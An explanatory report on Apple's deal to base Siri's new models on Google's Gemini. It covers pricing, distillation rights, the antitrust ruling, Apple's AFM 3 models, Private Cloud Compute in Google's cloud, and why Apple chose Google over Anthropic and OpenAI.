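| Apple's rights | Adapting the model and making smaller models from it | Reported by The Information |
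| Exclusivity | Unknown | Neither company has published the contract |

### What Gemini would do inside Siri

Bloomberg reported that Gemini would handle Siri's planner and summarizer, while some Siri features would stay on Apple's own models. Neither company has published the design, so this example only shows how such a system could work. Suppose a user asks, "When should I leave to pick my mother up from the airport?"

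1. Siri passes the request to the planner, along with a list of the tools available, such as message search, flight tracking and maps.
2. The planner breaks the request into steps: find the flight number in the user's messages, look up the landing time, and get the driving time to the airport. Its output is a set of instructions for other software, which the user never sees.
3. Siri's software carries out the instructions. Apple reportedly planned to use its own models to search personal data. In this case, the search finds the flight number, the flight lands at 6:40 p.m., and the drive takes 45 minutes.
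4. The planner checks whether anything is missing. If the messages mention two flights, it can add another search or have Siri ask the user which one is right.
5. The summarizer reads the results and writes the reply: the flight lands at 6:40, so leaving at about 6:00 gets the user there just afterwards.

The planner's mistakes tend to do more damage because every later step depends on the plan. If the planner looks up the wrong flight, the summarizer may write a clear and confident answer that is an hour off. The summarizer can also get the answer wrong when the plan is good, for example by confusing the departure time with the landing time.

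Reuters, summarizing Bloomberg, wrote that the partnership would not bring Google's AI search into Apple's operating systems and was separate from the earlier talks about offering Gemini as a chatbot in Siri.

### The price and the type of contract

In January 2026, the Financial Times reported that the deal would be a cloud computing contract. A person familiar with the agreement said the contract "could lead to Apple paying several billion dollars to Google over time", according to a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google Gemini to Provide Foundation for Some Apple Intelligence Features*.

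A total of "several billion" dollars fits Bloomberg's yearly figure if the contract lasts several years. At a constant $1 billion a year, Apple would pay $3 billion over three years and $5 billion over five. The investor Gene Munster estimated that the contract could be worth $5 billion to Google. But the yearly price can't be calculated from the total alone, because the payments might change over time. If Apple paid $1 billion in the first year and 25% more each year after that, it would pay about $5.8 billion over four years.

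9to5Mac took the Financial Times report as rough confirmation of Bloomberg's figure. The confirmation is fairly weak, because the newspaper gave neither a yearly price nor the length of the deal, and its source may have known Bloomberg's figure.

The type of contract affects how firm the price is. The Decoder's *Siri will get a Gemini-powered brain transplant as Apple bets on Google* had described the arrangement as a licensing deal, in which a customer typically pays for the right to use a model. Under a cloud contract, the customer typically pays for the computing and services it uses, often with a minimum spending commitment. The words "could lead to" suggest that at least part of Apple's bill depends on use. If so, $1 billion may be an estimate or a minimum.

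A cloud contract seems odd for a model that Apple planned to run on its own servers. Google may have used its usual contract for selling Gemini to businesses through its cloud division. Apple may also have needed Google's computers to train and adapt its version, or the companies may already have expected to move some of the work to Google. *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, published soon after the announcement, says that a more capable model would follow later in 2026 and might run on Google's servers.

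### The right to distill Gemini

The Information later reported that the agreement gave Apple much more freedom than previously known. According to a person with direct knowledge of it, Apple has complete access to the Gemini model in its own data centers. Apple can fine-tune the model to answer the way it wants, and can use the model to produce smaller ones, either for specific tasks or to run on Apple's devices.

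Engineers call this second use distillation. The large model acts as a "teacher" and the small one as a "student":

1. Engineers collect a large number of requests similar to those the student will have to handle.
2. The teacher processes each request. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, giving every possible next piece a probability. Engineers save these probabilities, or just the finished answer.
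3. The student processes the same requests and produces its own probabilities.
4. Training software measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and adjusts the student's parameters slightly to reduce the difference.
5. After many repetitions, engineers test the student on requests it has not seen.

A common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D* = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the teacher's probability for each option and *q* is the student's. It is zero when *p* and *q* are equal for every option.

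For example, suppose a user says, "Tell Anna I'm running late," and the model must choose an app. The teacher gives Messages a probability of 70 percent, WhatsApp 25 percent and email 5 percent. An untrained student might give them 50, 25 and 25 percent, for a divergence of about 0.16. If training moves the student to 68, 26 and 6 percent, the divergence falls to about 0.001.

An ordinary training example would contain only the correct choice, Messages. The teacher's probabilities also show that WhatsApp is a reasonable alternative and that email is a poor one, so the student can learn more from each request.

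A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't do this as well. It typically sees only the finished text and at most a few of the probabilities, and it pays for every request. Suppliers' standard terms also commonly forbid customers from using the answers to train competing models. If The Information's account is right, Apple can save all the probabilities and generate as many examples as its servers can handle.

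This right may be worth more to Apple than access to the large model alone, because a model with 1.2 trillion parameters is far too big to run on an iPhone, even when compressed to half a byte per parameter. At that compression, a model the size of Apple's earlier on-device one would need only 1.5 gigabytes. The smaller model could work without an internet connection and keep the user's data on the phone, and Apple would not have to pay for server time each time someone used it.

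Apple might also be able to keep using the distilled models after it stops paying Google, in which case part of the fee buys something permanent. If it has to delete them, it is only renting them too. The Information's account does not make clear which terms apply, and this is probably the most valuable detail still missing.

Apple would still depend partly on Google after distillation. A student model with one four-hundredth of the teacher model's parameters can't store all the same information, so it works best on a narrow range of tasks, and it tends to reproduce the teacher's mistakes. Complex planning would probably still need a large model, and Apple would need access to each new version of Gemini to benefit from Google's improvements.

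### Google's payments for search

Google pays Apple far more than Apple reportedly pays Google. Apple makes Google the default search engine in its Safari browser and receives a share of the advertising revenue from those Safari searches. The court in Google's antitrust case put Apple's share at an estimated $20 billion worldwide in 2022.

The size of Google's search payments to Apple shows that Apple can easily afford Gemini, but not that Google set a low price, because the two companies are paying for different things. Google pays to reach people who will see its advertisements, and each additional search can earn it more money. Apple pays for technology that earns Google no advertising revenue. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* calls Apple's fee inexpensive compared with the search payments and credits Apple with playing the suppliers off against each other.

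The two deals may still affect each other. If Siri answers more questions itself, people may search less in Safari, and Google would then pay Apple less in shared search revenue. A 5 percent fall in those payments from $20 billion would cost Apple another $1 billion a year, as much as the reported Gemini fee.

In May 2025, before the new Siri existed, Eddy Cue testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, and he thought AI chatbots were a likely cause. AppleInsider's *Google's AI search monetization failure is costing Apple revenue* (November 2026) reported that the search deal was not quite as lucrative as before, apparently because of changes in how people search.

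### What the antitrust ruling allowed

The government had asked Judge Mehta to ban nearly all of Google's payments for search placement, including those to Apple. In his September ruling (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2025), he accepted the reasoning behind a ban, which was that the payments give phone makers and browser developers a strong incentive to stay with Google and so make it hard for competitors to gain users. But he refused to impose a ban "at this time".

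Mehta's first concern was for the companies that Google pays. Without the payments, they could keep Google as the default and receive nothing, or accept less money from a weaker search engine. Cue had testified that Apple would still choose Google because it was best for customers. Google would then have saved billions of dollars a year that it had been paying Apple, and Mehta thought it could use that money to strengthen its lead.

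Mehta also feared that a ban would hurt consumers through higher phone prices and less innovation. He cited a study that modeled making Bing the default on desktop browsers. In the model, Google's market share fell significantly, but many users ended up with a search engine they liked less.

The growth of AI made Judge Mehta more willing to let Google's payments continue. Investors had once avoided companies that competed with Google in search, but they were now putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI products that might. Mehta said he would reconsider banning the payments if competition did not recover.

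He also applied some of the new restrictions to Google's AI products, including the Gemini app. Chatbots answer many of the same questions as search engines, and he did not want Google to dominate the chatbot market with the methods it had used in search. Google may pay companies to install or promote the Gemini app, but it may not require them to exclude competing AI products.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), dated December 5, set out the detailed rules about five weeks before Apple and Google announced their collaboration. Two of them could matter to Apple:

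- Google may not require a company to distribute or use a Google AI product, or reward it for doing so, under an agreement that lasts more than one year.
- Google may pay to be the default in an Apple feature such as Safari or Siri, but the payment may not depend on Apple making it the default elsewhere. Such an agreement must end after a year and let Apple promote competing search and AI products.

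Apple and Google call their collaboration multi-year, although these rules limit some agreements to one year. That limit probably covers only agreements in which Google requires or rewards the use of its products. Under the reported terms, Apple is instead paying Google for a component of Apple's own assistant.

The judgment's definitions also seem to favor the companies. They cover Google AI products for which answering questions on a wide variety of topics is a principal function, such as the Gemini app. An unbranded model that plans Siri's steps may fall outside that definition.

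However, the definitions include software and features as well as apps, and the rewards that Google is barred from offering under a longer agreement include preferential licensing terms. If Google gave Apple a low price in return for a promise to use Gemini in Siri for several years, the government could argue that the limit applies. No court is known to have considered the question.

### Does the deal give Google too much power?

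Elon Musk objected within hours of the announcement, according to 9to5Mac's *Unsurprisingly, Elon Musk reacts poorly to Apple’s new Google Gemini deal*. He called the deal an "unreasonable concentration of power for Google", which already controls Android and the Chrome browser. Molla, in *Tesla’s Elon Musk says AI deal with Apple*, notes that Musk's xAI has a competing model. xAI was also suing Apple at the time. Musk therefore had a motive to criticize the agreement, but his point about Android does not depend on it.

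Joux (2026), who has no competing product to sell, makes a similar point in *Apple s’associe à Alphabet pour intégrer Gemini aux iPhone*. Gemini is now on smartphones that run either major operating system, though iPhone users do not see its name.

Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson is more concerned about Apple in *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google* (2026). She warns that Apple may come to rely too much on a competitor, giving Google leverage when the contract comes up for renewal. Google could then raise the price or keep its newest models for Android. Apple would have some leverage too, since Google depends on it for searches and Apple could continue to use any distilled models that the contract lets it keep.

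Musk's objection is about the wider market, and search is a useful comparison. Default placement strengthened Google's search monopoly partly because it brought Google more searches, and Google used the data from them to improve its search engine. Competitors with fewer searches fell further behind. The reported Gemini deal should not have the same effect. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* says the deal does not require Apple to share data, and Fortune notes that Apple does not let partners train their models on its users' data. Google also gains no direct relationship with iPhone users if its name does not appear.

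Google was also far from dominating chatbots when Mehta examined the market. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT had about 85 percent of the US market in December 2024, compared with 7 percent for Gemini. Those figures are old and count only people who use the chatbots directly, so they would exclude use of Gemini through Siri.

Google could still gain power in less direct ways. It receives revenue that might have gone to Anthropic or OpenAI, and its engineers learn how to adapt a model to another company's products. Access to a good model at a low price could also weaken Apple's reasons to spend heavily on its own. Mehta suggested that Google's search payments had similarly discouraged Apple from building its own search engine, and Cue said he couldn't disagree.

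No regulator is publicly known to have challenged the Gemini contract. In July 2026, the European Union was demanding that Google give other companies' AI agents broader access to Android within a year, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google and Apple are clashing with the EU over the future* (2026). It made the demand under its Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest technology companies can use their control of platforms. Broader access could help competing assistants work on Android phones, but it would not affect what Google supplies to Apple.

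EU officials have also rejected Apple's claim that the Digital Markets Act delayed the new Siri's release in Europe. They replied that it was up to Apple to make products that follow the rules, according to Geo News' *EU rejects Apple blame for delayed Siri AI rollout* (2026). The dispute was about Apple's control of its own devices, not its choice of Google.

Apple may still be free to use other suppliers, which is the main reply to both objections. Cue had insisted on that freedom in his 2024 talks with Google, and neither company described the 2026 agreement as exclusive. According to iDrop News, Apple said the agreement would not affect the ChatGPT option in Siri. But Munster expected that option to "die on the vine", because using two large models would make little economic sense for Apple. iDrop News adds that a Siri running on Gemini would need much less help from another chatbot.

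Keeping ChatGPT as an option would not make Gemini easier to replace inside Siri. If Apple has promised Google a minimum amount of cloud spending, it would have to keep paying that amount while also paying a new supplier. Apple could prepare for a switch by keeping the planner's instructions in a format that other models can produce and by regularly testing those models on the same tasks.

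## What did Apple build with Google's technology, and does it match the reports?

Apple built five models with Google's help, and only one runs in Google's cloud. Apple described them on June 8, 2026, the day it introduced Siri AI, in a research article, a security article and a talk for journalists. Until then, nearly everything known about the technology had come from unnamed sources. Apple's account matches their reports about the supplier but differs on where the most capable model runs. It omits the price of the deal and the size of that model.

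### The five models

Apple calls the family the third generation of Apple Foundation Models, or AFM 3. The details in the table come from Apple's research article.

| Model | Where it runs | What it is for | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | Text and image understanding | 3 billion |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On more powerful devices | Siri's new voices, dictation | 20 billion, with 1 to 4 billion active at a time |
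| AFM 3 Cloud | Apple's servers | Most requests that need a server | Not published |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Apple's servers | Creating and editing images | Not published |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips in Google's cloud | Complex reasoning and tasks that use other software | Not published |

AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion parameters, which would normally make it too big for a phone's working memory. Apple keeps the whole model in flash storage, where the phone also keeps apps and photos, and loads only the parts that a request needs. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model picks new sub-networks for each piece of text, but flash storage is too slow for that. Apple's model therefore picks one set for the whole prompt and updates it from time to time while writing the answer. It needs at least an iPhone 17 Pro, or certain iPads and Macs, according to Krause's *Apple Foundation Modelle*.

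Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, measured this model on a MacBook Pro without opening its files. All 20 billion parameters fit in a 4.95-gigabyte file, or about a quarter of a byte each. The model and its safety filters used 2.0 gibibytes of memory shortly after a long request, compared with about 15 for an open model of the same class. Apple's model came last of four in math, but Apple's developer guide already advises against using it for math.

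### What Gemini contributed

Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, told journalists that Apple had trained four of the models on proprietary data and "refined" them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models", according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant*. Frontier models are a company's most capable ones, but he did not say which Gemini versions Apple used. Refining a model on another model's outputs is called distillation, and The Information had earlier reported that the contract allows it.

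Subramanya described the quality of the fifth model, Cloud Pro, as "similar to Gemini frontier models", but did not say how Apple made it. MacRumors interpreted Google's contribution as "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini", but Subramanya's remark about outputs did not cover Cloud Pro.

Apple also wrote that all the models "shared a common initial foundation" before engineers specialized them. This could mean that they began as the same trained model, which engineers then cut down or expanded, or only that they shared data and an early training method. If the foundation was a version of Gemini, Google contributed much more than example answers. Apple trained the models on TPUs, chips that Google designs and rents to many companies, so their use does not show whether the foundation was Gemini.

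Simon also found a link to Google in Core Advanced's tokenizer, the part of a language model that splits text into pieces. Its vocabulary has 262,144 entries, the same number as in Gemma 3, a Google model that anyone can download. Distillation is easier when the teacher and student models split text the same way, because engineers can then compare their probabilities piece by piece. But a matching tokenizer would also be likely if Apple had started from one of Google's models.

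Bloomberg Law's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) quotes Craig Federighi as saying that Apple uses "none of the models that Google deploys to its customers". According to the longer transcript in 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*, Apple also uses no code from the Gemini app and does not rely on Google Search. Siri AI uses Apple's own World Knowledge Service for current events and other general knowledge, which seems to confirm Mark Gurman's January report that Apple built its own search feature.

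Federighi also said that Apple does not use the infrastructure that serves models to Google's customers. Cloud Pro does run in Google's data centers, so he probably meant the software that runs the models and handles requests. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, write that Google and Apple built a serving platform together for this purpose.

### Is there still a 1.2-trillion-parameter Gemini?

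Press reports continued to describe a custom Gemini-based model after Apple's announcement. According to The Next Web's *Apple rebuilt Siri on Google’s AI and Nvidia’s chips*, the new Siri runs on one with 1.2 trillion parameters in Google's cloud. The article also describes all five models as distilled from Gemini and built for Apple's chips, whereas Subramanya said this of only four.

Federighi's statement does not rule out such a model. If Google made a version of Gemini only for Apple, it would not be one that Google deploys to its customers. Apple's written descriptions are no more specific. In January, the two companies said that Apple's models would be "based on" Gemini. In June, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* described the use of "the technologies behind" Gemini, and NVIDIA called the models "custom-built by Apple and Google". At least three explanations fit these words:

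- Cloud Pro is the reported Gemini model under an Apple name. Its job resembles the one that Bloomberg described for Gemini, which was to plan Siri's steps, and Apple reportedly used its own name for Google's model internally.
- Apple trained Cloud Pro with Google's help, and the 1.2-trillion-parameter model served as a teacher for the other four.
- Apple and Google changed their plans after Bloomberg reported the size in November 2025, when they had not yet signed the agreement.

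The first explanation is the simplest, because it doesn't require a second very large model or a change of plan. A published parameter count for Cloud Pro would help show which explanation is right, but Apple would also have to explain how it trained the model.

### Keeping Private Cloud Compute private in Google's cloud

Whoever runs a data center usually controls its machines and could, in principle, read the data on them. When Apple put Cloud Pro in Google's cloud, it therefore had to protect users' requests from the company that owns the building. Apple says that it kept the same five requirements it set for its own servers in 2024:

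- Stateless computation: a server uses a request only to answer it and keeps nothing afterward.
- Enforceable guarantees: the technology has to enforce the privacy promises, so that users need not rely on a company's policy.
- No privileged runtime access: staff have no special way into a running server, even to fix a fault.
- Non-targetability: an attacker cannot single out one person's requests without attacking the whole system.
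- Verifiable transparency: outside researchers can check that the servers run the software Apple has published.

Apple's own servers use its own chips, but the new ones combine Nvidia's graphics processors, Intel's main processors and Google's Titan security chip. The Nvidia and Intel chips support confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is working on it. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) describes them as layers of trust, with Titan at the base. In simplified form, a request works like this:

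1. The server's hardware produces a signed fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
2. The iPhone checks the signature and whether Apple has approved that software. If either check fails, the phone sends nothing.
3. The phone encrypts the request so that only the approved software can open it.
4. The model answers inside the protected area, and the server discards the request.

The hardware that produces the fingerprint is the weak point, because a compromised chip could report the approved fingerprint for altered software. For any component that could leak users' data, Apple therefore requires proof rooted in hardware from at least two independent vendors. It also keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the system, so that nobody can add or swap one unnoticed. The encryption keys are kept in a separate virtual machine, isolated from outside input.

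Apple supplements confidential computing by applying its rules to all the software on the machine, including the layers a cloud provider would normally control. It does so partly because attackers can sometimes infer secrets from side effects such as a chip's timing.

These protections are strong as described, but they were not complete when Apple announced them. Apple said the Google servers would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set" during the summer test period. It promised to publish all the software, give researchers access to live servers and update its security guide later in the year. The Next Web noted in June that nobody had published an independent audit of the Google part. Google's engineers vouch for the system, but they are not independent because they helped build it.

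The location matters because Cloud Pro handles complex tasks, which may require reading private messages. Apple's System Orchestrator software routes each request either to a model on the device or to a server. Subramanya said the goal was to match each request with the model that gives the best answer with the least delay. Apple has not published the share of requests that go to Google's data centers.

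### How much better are the new models?

Apple had its own graders compare answers from its new and old models. They preferred AFM 3 Cloud on 64.7 percent of text prompts and its 2025 predecessor on 8.7 percent. The remaining 26.6 percent were presumably ties, so when the graders had a preference, they chose the new model about 88 percent of the time. The smaller AFM 3 Core had a narrower lead, 45.6 percent to 23.3 percent.

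The graders also scored answers one at a time. AFM 3 Cloud's overall satisfaction score was about 36 percent higher than the 2025 model's, and Cloud Pro's was about 10 percent higher than AFM 3 Cloud's. If the two figures come from comparable tests, Cloud Pro scored about 50 percent higher than the 2025 model, since 1.36 × 1.10 is about 1.5. Most of that gain would come from AFM 3 Cloud, which runs on Apple's own chips, and a smaller part from Cloud Pro, which runs in Google's cloud.

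That comparison may understate Cloud Pro's abilities. Apple built it for tasks with many steps, where small differences in reliability add up, and the published scores do not cover such tasks separately. Cloud Pro's lead was larger in math, at 14 percent.

Apple compared its new models only with its own earlier ones, so these figures do not show that Google was the best supplier. A model refined with Claude's outputs might have improved as much, or more. The tests also do not isolate Google's contribution, because Apple changed the design of its models and greatly increased their training at the same time. Some of the improvement would probably have come without Gemini.

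In 2025 Apple published comparisons with selected competitors' models of similar or greater size, and its own models had mixed results, according to *Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile*. Apple left such comparisons out in 2026, so the most useful evidence about its choice is missing, though the omission does not mean that the new models did badly.

Apple promised more evaluations and benchmarks in a technical report "later this summer". The previous year's report came out on July 17, within weeks of the June announcement (Apple, 2025). The 2026 report had apparently not come out by early December. In late October, Simon noted that Apple had not published a model card (the page where developers usually describe a model) for Core Advanced.

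### Which reports were right?

The table compares the main reported claims with what Apple and Google have since said or done. "Confirmed" means that at least one of the companies has publicly stated the claim, not that an outsider has checked it.

| Reported claim | What is known now | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Google supplies technology for the new Siri | Both companies announced it in January 2026 | Confirmed |
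| Apple pays about $1 billion a year | Neither company has published a price | Open |
| Google's model has 1.2 trillion parameters | Apple has not published the size of any server model | Open |
| Google's model runs on Apple's own servers | The most capable model runs in Google's cloud, and the two other server models run on Apple's chips | Contradicted for the most capable model |
| Apple can make smaller models from Gemini | Apple refined four models with Gemini's outputs | Confirmed, though the contract terms are unpublished |
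| Apple built its own search feature for Siri | Federighi said Siri does not rely on Google Search | Confirmed |
| The new Siri arrives in spring 2026 | Apple released it in September 2026 | Contradicted |
| Gemini is a stopgap until Apple's own model is ready | The companies call the collaboration multi-year and have not said what follows | Open |

The two contradicted claims were about plans, so they may have been accurate when Bloomberg published them. Apple could have intended to run the largest model itself and then found that Nvidia's chips worked better. Sebastien Marineau-Mes, a software vice president at Apple, said the company had wanted to use Nvidia's latest technology, according to MacRumors. That explains the choice of chips, but not when Apple made it.

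### The release and the reviews

Apple released Siri AI with iOS 27 in the week of September 14, 2026, about 27 months after it first promised a more personal Siri. The announcement lists two of the abilities Apple advertised in 2024, personal context and onscreen awareness, and adds answers from the web on almost any topic.

iPhone and iPad users in the European Union did not get it with that release. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) blames regulators for rejecting its proposals on supporting other assistants safely, an explanation that EU officials dispute. Apple said it would still offer Siri AI there on Macs and the Vision Pro headset.

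Reviewers mostly liked the test versions of Siri AI. Bhutani (2026), in *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini*, called it "off to a solid start". After a month of daily use, Gizmodo's *Apple F*cking Did It* called it "a quiet game-changer", while Engadget's *iOS 27 preview* found it "practical but plain". Tom's Guide's *I spent a week with Siri AI* called its conversations less fluid than those in Google's Gemini Live and found that Siri often stumbled on follow-up questions. Apple may have fixed some of these faults before the release.

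After iOS 27 came out, the technology writer David Pogue tried 125 requests, according to *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (Christoffel, 2026). The headline suggests that at least 100 of them, or 80 percent, worked. Pogue's result can't be compared with Robby Walker's figures for the unfinished features, because the two men judged different requests.

Federico Viticci, the founder of MacStories, gave the most useful review for judging Google's contribution because he assessed the models separately from the rest of the product. In July, he called Siri AI "a much better Siri" and expected it to be very successful (*Siri AI and Apple's Trickle-Up Strategy*). In September, he praised it as "a breath of fresh air" but found its underlying models "subpar compared to the competition" (*iOS and iPadOS 27*). He could not see it replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond simple questions.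 In his view, its advantages are that Apple builds it into the device, gives it access to the user's personal information and lets it act inside apps. Apple could have offered all three with another supplier's model.

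## Which criteria decided the choice?

Price is the best-supported explanation for why Apple chose Google over Anthropic, but it probably mattered only among models that Apple already considered good enough. The evidence comes from unnamed sources. The one reason Apple itself has given is that, "after careful evaluation," it found Google's technology to be "the most capable foundation" for its models, as the two companies wrote in a joint statement on Google's blog on January 12, 2026.

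They did not name the other candidates, explain how Apple measured capability or mention a price.

### What Apple's executives added

On a call with financial analysts on January 29, Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, said that Apple had "basically determined" that Google's technology would be the most capable foundation, and that the collaboration would let Apple "innovate in a key way" (transcript in Snell, 2026, *This is Tim*). He was answering Ben Reitzes of the research firm Melius, who had asked how Apple reached its decision and whether it might share revenue with Google, as it does in search. Cook declined to answer the revenue question, saying that Apple was not releasing details of the arrangement.

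Another analyst asked how Apple's own models would differ from those of outside companies. Cook told him to think of what would power the personalized Siri "as a collaboration with Google" and said Apple would also continue some work independently. AppleInsider reported that Cook told CNBC the same day, "We're not changing our privacy rules."

Analysts raised the subject again on the April 30 call. Cook said the collaboration and Apple's independent work were both going well, according to notes by MacDailyNews (2026). Wamsi Mohan of Bank of America asked which parts of its AI Apple would develop itself and which it would leave to partners. Cook answered only that Apple was investing more and that its research spending was growing faster than the company, according to a transcript by Six Colors (2026).

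Cook's answer in January deserves some weight because shareholders can sue a company that misleads them. But "most capable foundation" is a judgment not tied to any specific measure, so it would be very hard to prove false.

### Capability

If capability decided the choice, Gemini should have ranked first in Apple's tests, and Apple should have preferred it even at the same price as Claude. Apple's statement supports this explanation, but Bloomberg's reporting contradicts it. Claude reportedly still ranked above Gemini in September 2025, when Apple was already testing a version of Gemini that Google had made for Apple.

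Capability explains why Apple looked for an outside model even though its own models required no license fee. Apple may therefore have treated capability as a minimum standard, which Claude and Gemini met and its own models did not.

### Price

If price decided the choice, Apple would have signed with Anthropic had the two offers cost the same. Nobody can test that, but it fits the reported order of events: Apple preferred Claude, disagreed with Anthropic about money, widened its search and then agreed to a lower price with Google.

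Price can't have been the only criterion. Apple could have saved the whole fee by staying with its own models. Two rules would both give price a large role, though they treat Claude's reported lead differently:

- Apple may have set a minimum quality and taken the cheapest model that reached it. Claude's lead would then have counted for nothing, however large it was.
- Apple may have weighed extra quality against extra cost. In that case the size of the lead mattered, and so did the size of the price difference.

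A rough calculation shows how much the second rule depends on Anthropic's uncertain price. Apple's gross margin on products was 40.7 percent, chief financial officer Kevan Parekh said on the January call. If Claude cost $0.5 billion a year more than Gemini, Apple would need about $1.2 billion a year in additional product sales to recover the difference, or 1.4 percent of the $85.3 billion in iPhone revenue it had just reported for a single quarter. If Anthropic's fee started at $1.5 billion and doubled every year, the difference in the third year would be $5 billion, and Apple would need about $12.3 billion in additional sales. A slightly better Siri might plausibly bring in an extra $1.2 billion, but it would be unlikely to bring in $12.3 billion.

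Google could also offer Apple a convenient way to pay. Siegler suggested that Google could subtract the fee from what it owes Apple for searches, paying $24 billion instead of $25 billion. Gemini would cost Apple just as much, because Apple's search income would fall by the amount of the fee. The arrangement might have made the negotiation easier, but nobody has reported that the companies used it.

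All the reported prices come from unnamed sources. If Anthropic's real offer was close to Google's, this explanation would lose most of its force.

### Hosting that meets Apple's privacy rules

Apple's privacy rules probably eliminated any supplier that would not let its model run on servers Apple controlled. The rules shaped the search, since heise online reported that Apple's 2025 tests covered this requirement.

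There is no evidence that the rules favored Google over Anthropic. Anthropic reportedly already lets Apple run Claude on Apple's servers for internal work. The Next Web reports that Google's contract forbids it to train future models on Apple users' data, but any supplier could have accepted such a clause.

Google had a clearer advantage in the data centers it could offer. Apple's most capable new model runs in Google's cloud, so Google supplied both the technology and a place to run it. Anthropic was short of computing power in 2026 and may have been earlier. Apple could still have run Claude in another company's cloud, but it would have needed a second large contract and a third company's cooperation on security.

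It is unclear whether Apple already planned to use Google's data centers when it chose Gemini. On the January call, the analyst Samik Chatterjee asked whether the deal changed Apple's plans for its private cloud. Parekh declined to discuss the arrangement but said Apple generally uses both its own and other companies' data center capacity. Another analyst asked whether Apple had reserved enough capacity for the new Siri. Cook said demand was hard to estimate and that Apple either had the capacity or was adding it.

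Cook also said that Apple would continue to run its AI on its devices and in Private Cloud Compute. 9to5Mac cautiously took this to mean Apple's own infrastructure. His statement was still accurate in June only because Apple had extended Private Cloud Compute to machines in Google's buildings. He may have chosen the wording with that plan in mind, or Apple may have decided later.

### The right to adapt the model

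Apple had good reason to favor a supplier that would let it alter the model, shrink it and present it under Apple's name. The reported agreement with Google lets Apple fine-tune and distill Gemini on its own, and ask Google to change how the model works. Siri's answers also carry no Google or Gemini branding, according to 9to5Mac (2026), which relays a report by The Information.

Apple's actions suggest that it valued this right. It refined four of its five new models with Gemini's outputs, including both that run on its devices. Hamza Mudassir, who teaches strategy at the University of Cambridge, gave one possible reason in *Google wins big in AI deal with Apple* (Kahn and Nolan, 2026). He thought Apple might be struggling with the power AI models use on a phone and the heat they produce, and that a partnership would give it time to improve its compression methods.

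Nobody has reported whether Anthropic or OpenAI offered similar rights. Both would have had reason to hesitate, because selling access to models is a large part of their business and distillation could help Apple replace them. Google runs the same risk but has far more income from other sources.

Price may also be hard to separate from the rights Apple wanted. Anthropic may have asked for a high fee because Apple wanted to distill Claude. If Google included that right for $1 billion a year, Apple got more for less money, and comparing prices alone would understate the difference between the offers.

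### The supplier as a rival or partner

Apple chose Google even though the two compete in phones, so rivalry alone did not rule out a supplier. Google develops Android and sells Pixel phones. Its technology also drives much of Galaxy AI, the AI features on Samsung's phones, according to RTÉ's *Apple, Google strike Gemini deal for revamped Siri*. Concern about competition would have favored Anthropic, which is not known to make phones or other consumer devices.

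Rivalry with Apple may have counted against OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in December 2025 that he saw Apple as OpenAI's main long-term rival, according to Kahn and Nolan. They add that Apple's reliance on ChatGPT gave OpenAI a good view of Siri's abilities, which could have helped OpenAI design a competing device. Google also competes with the iPhone, but it earns a great deal from iPhone users' searches, so it has a reason to keep Apple's business healthy.

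Apple at first gave priority to Anthropic and OpenAI because it was uncertain whether a court would end its search deal with Google, according to Christoffel in *Apple ‘runs on Anthropic,’ says Mark Gurman*. The search partnership later reportedly counted in Google's favor. This suggests that Apple didn't simply prefer its existing partner, since Google should then have been the favorite from the start.

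Google's size may also have helped. A company that plans to use a supplier for several years has to consider whether the supplier can keep paying for new models. Google's parent, Alphabet, was worth more than $4 trillion after the announcement. Siegler was not surprised that Apple would choose such a company over a startup.

### The three suppliers compared

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
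|---|---|---|---|
| Quality in Apple's tests | Reportedly first | Reportedly behind Claude | Reportedly behind Claude, though Apple calls Google's technology the "most capable foundation" |
| Yearly price | Reportedly more than $1.5 billion | Reportedly at least $1 billion at first, on thin evidence | Reportedly about $1 billion |
| Running on Apple's servers | Reportedly yes for internal tools; unknown for Siri | Unknown | Reportedly yes |
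| Use of the supplier's own data centers | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, for Apple's most capable model |
| Fine-tuning by Apple | Unknown | Unknown | Reportedly yes |
| Making smaller models | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Competing devices | None known | In development | Android and Pixel phones |
| Existing business with Apple | Claude for Apple's employees, reportedly | ChatGPT option in Siri | Search deal |
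| Willingness to supply a custom model | Yes, at a price Apple reportedly would not pay | Reportedly declined in fall 2025 | Yes |

Most of the unknowns concern the losing suppliers' terms. Google may look strong on adaptation partly because reporters investigated the contract Apple signed and had less reason to investigate offers that didn't lead to one.

### Why did Apple call Google's technology the most capable?

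Claude's reported lead in 2025 seems to conflict with Apple's statement in January 2026. Newer Gemini models may have changed the ranking. Independent tests can help check this, although they did not cover Siri's tasks or the version of Gemini that Google made for Apple.

The table uses two indexes that combine many tests into one score. The June 2025 scores come from *o3-pro*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. The other scores come from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Its *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025) gives the scores for November 2025, The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* and *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* report those for early 2026, and Artificial Analysis (2026) gives those for November 2026. The two indexes use different scales, and Artificial Analysis changed its own between the second and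 third rows, so scores are comparable only within a row.

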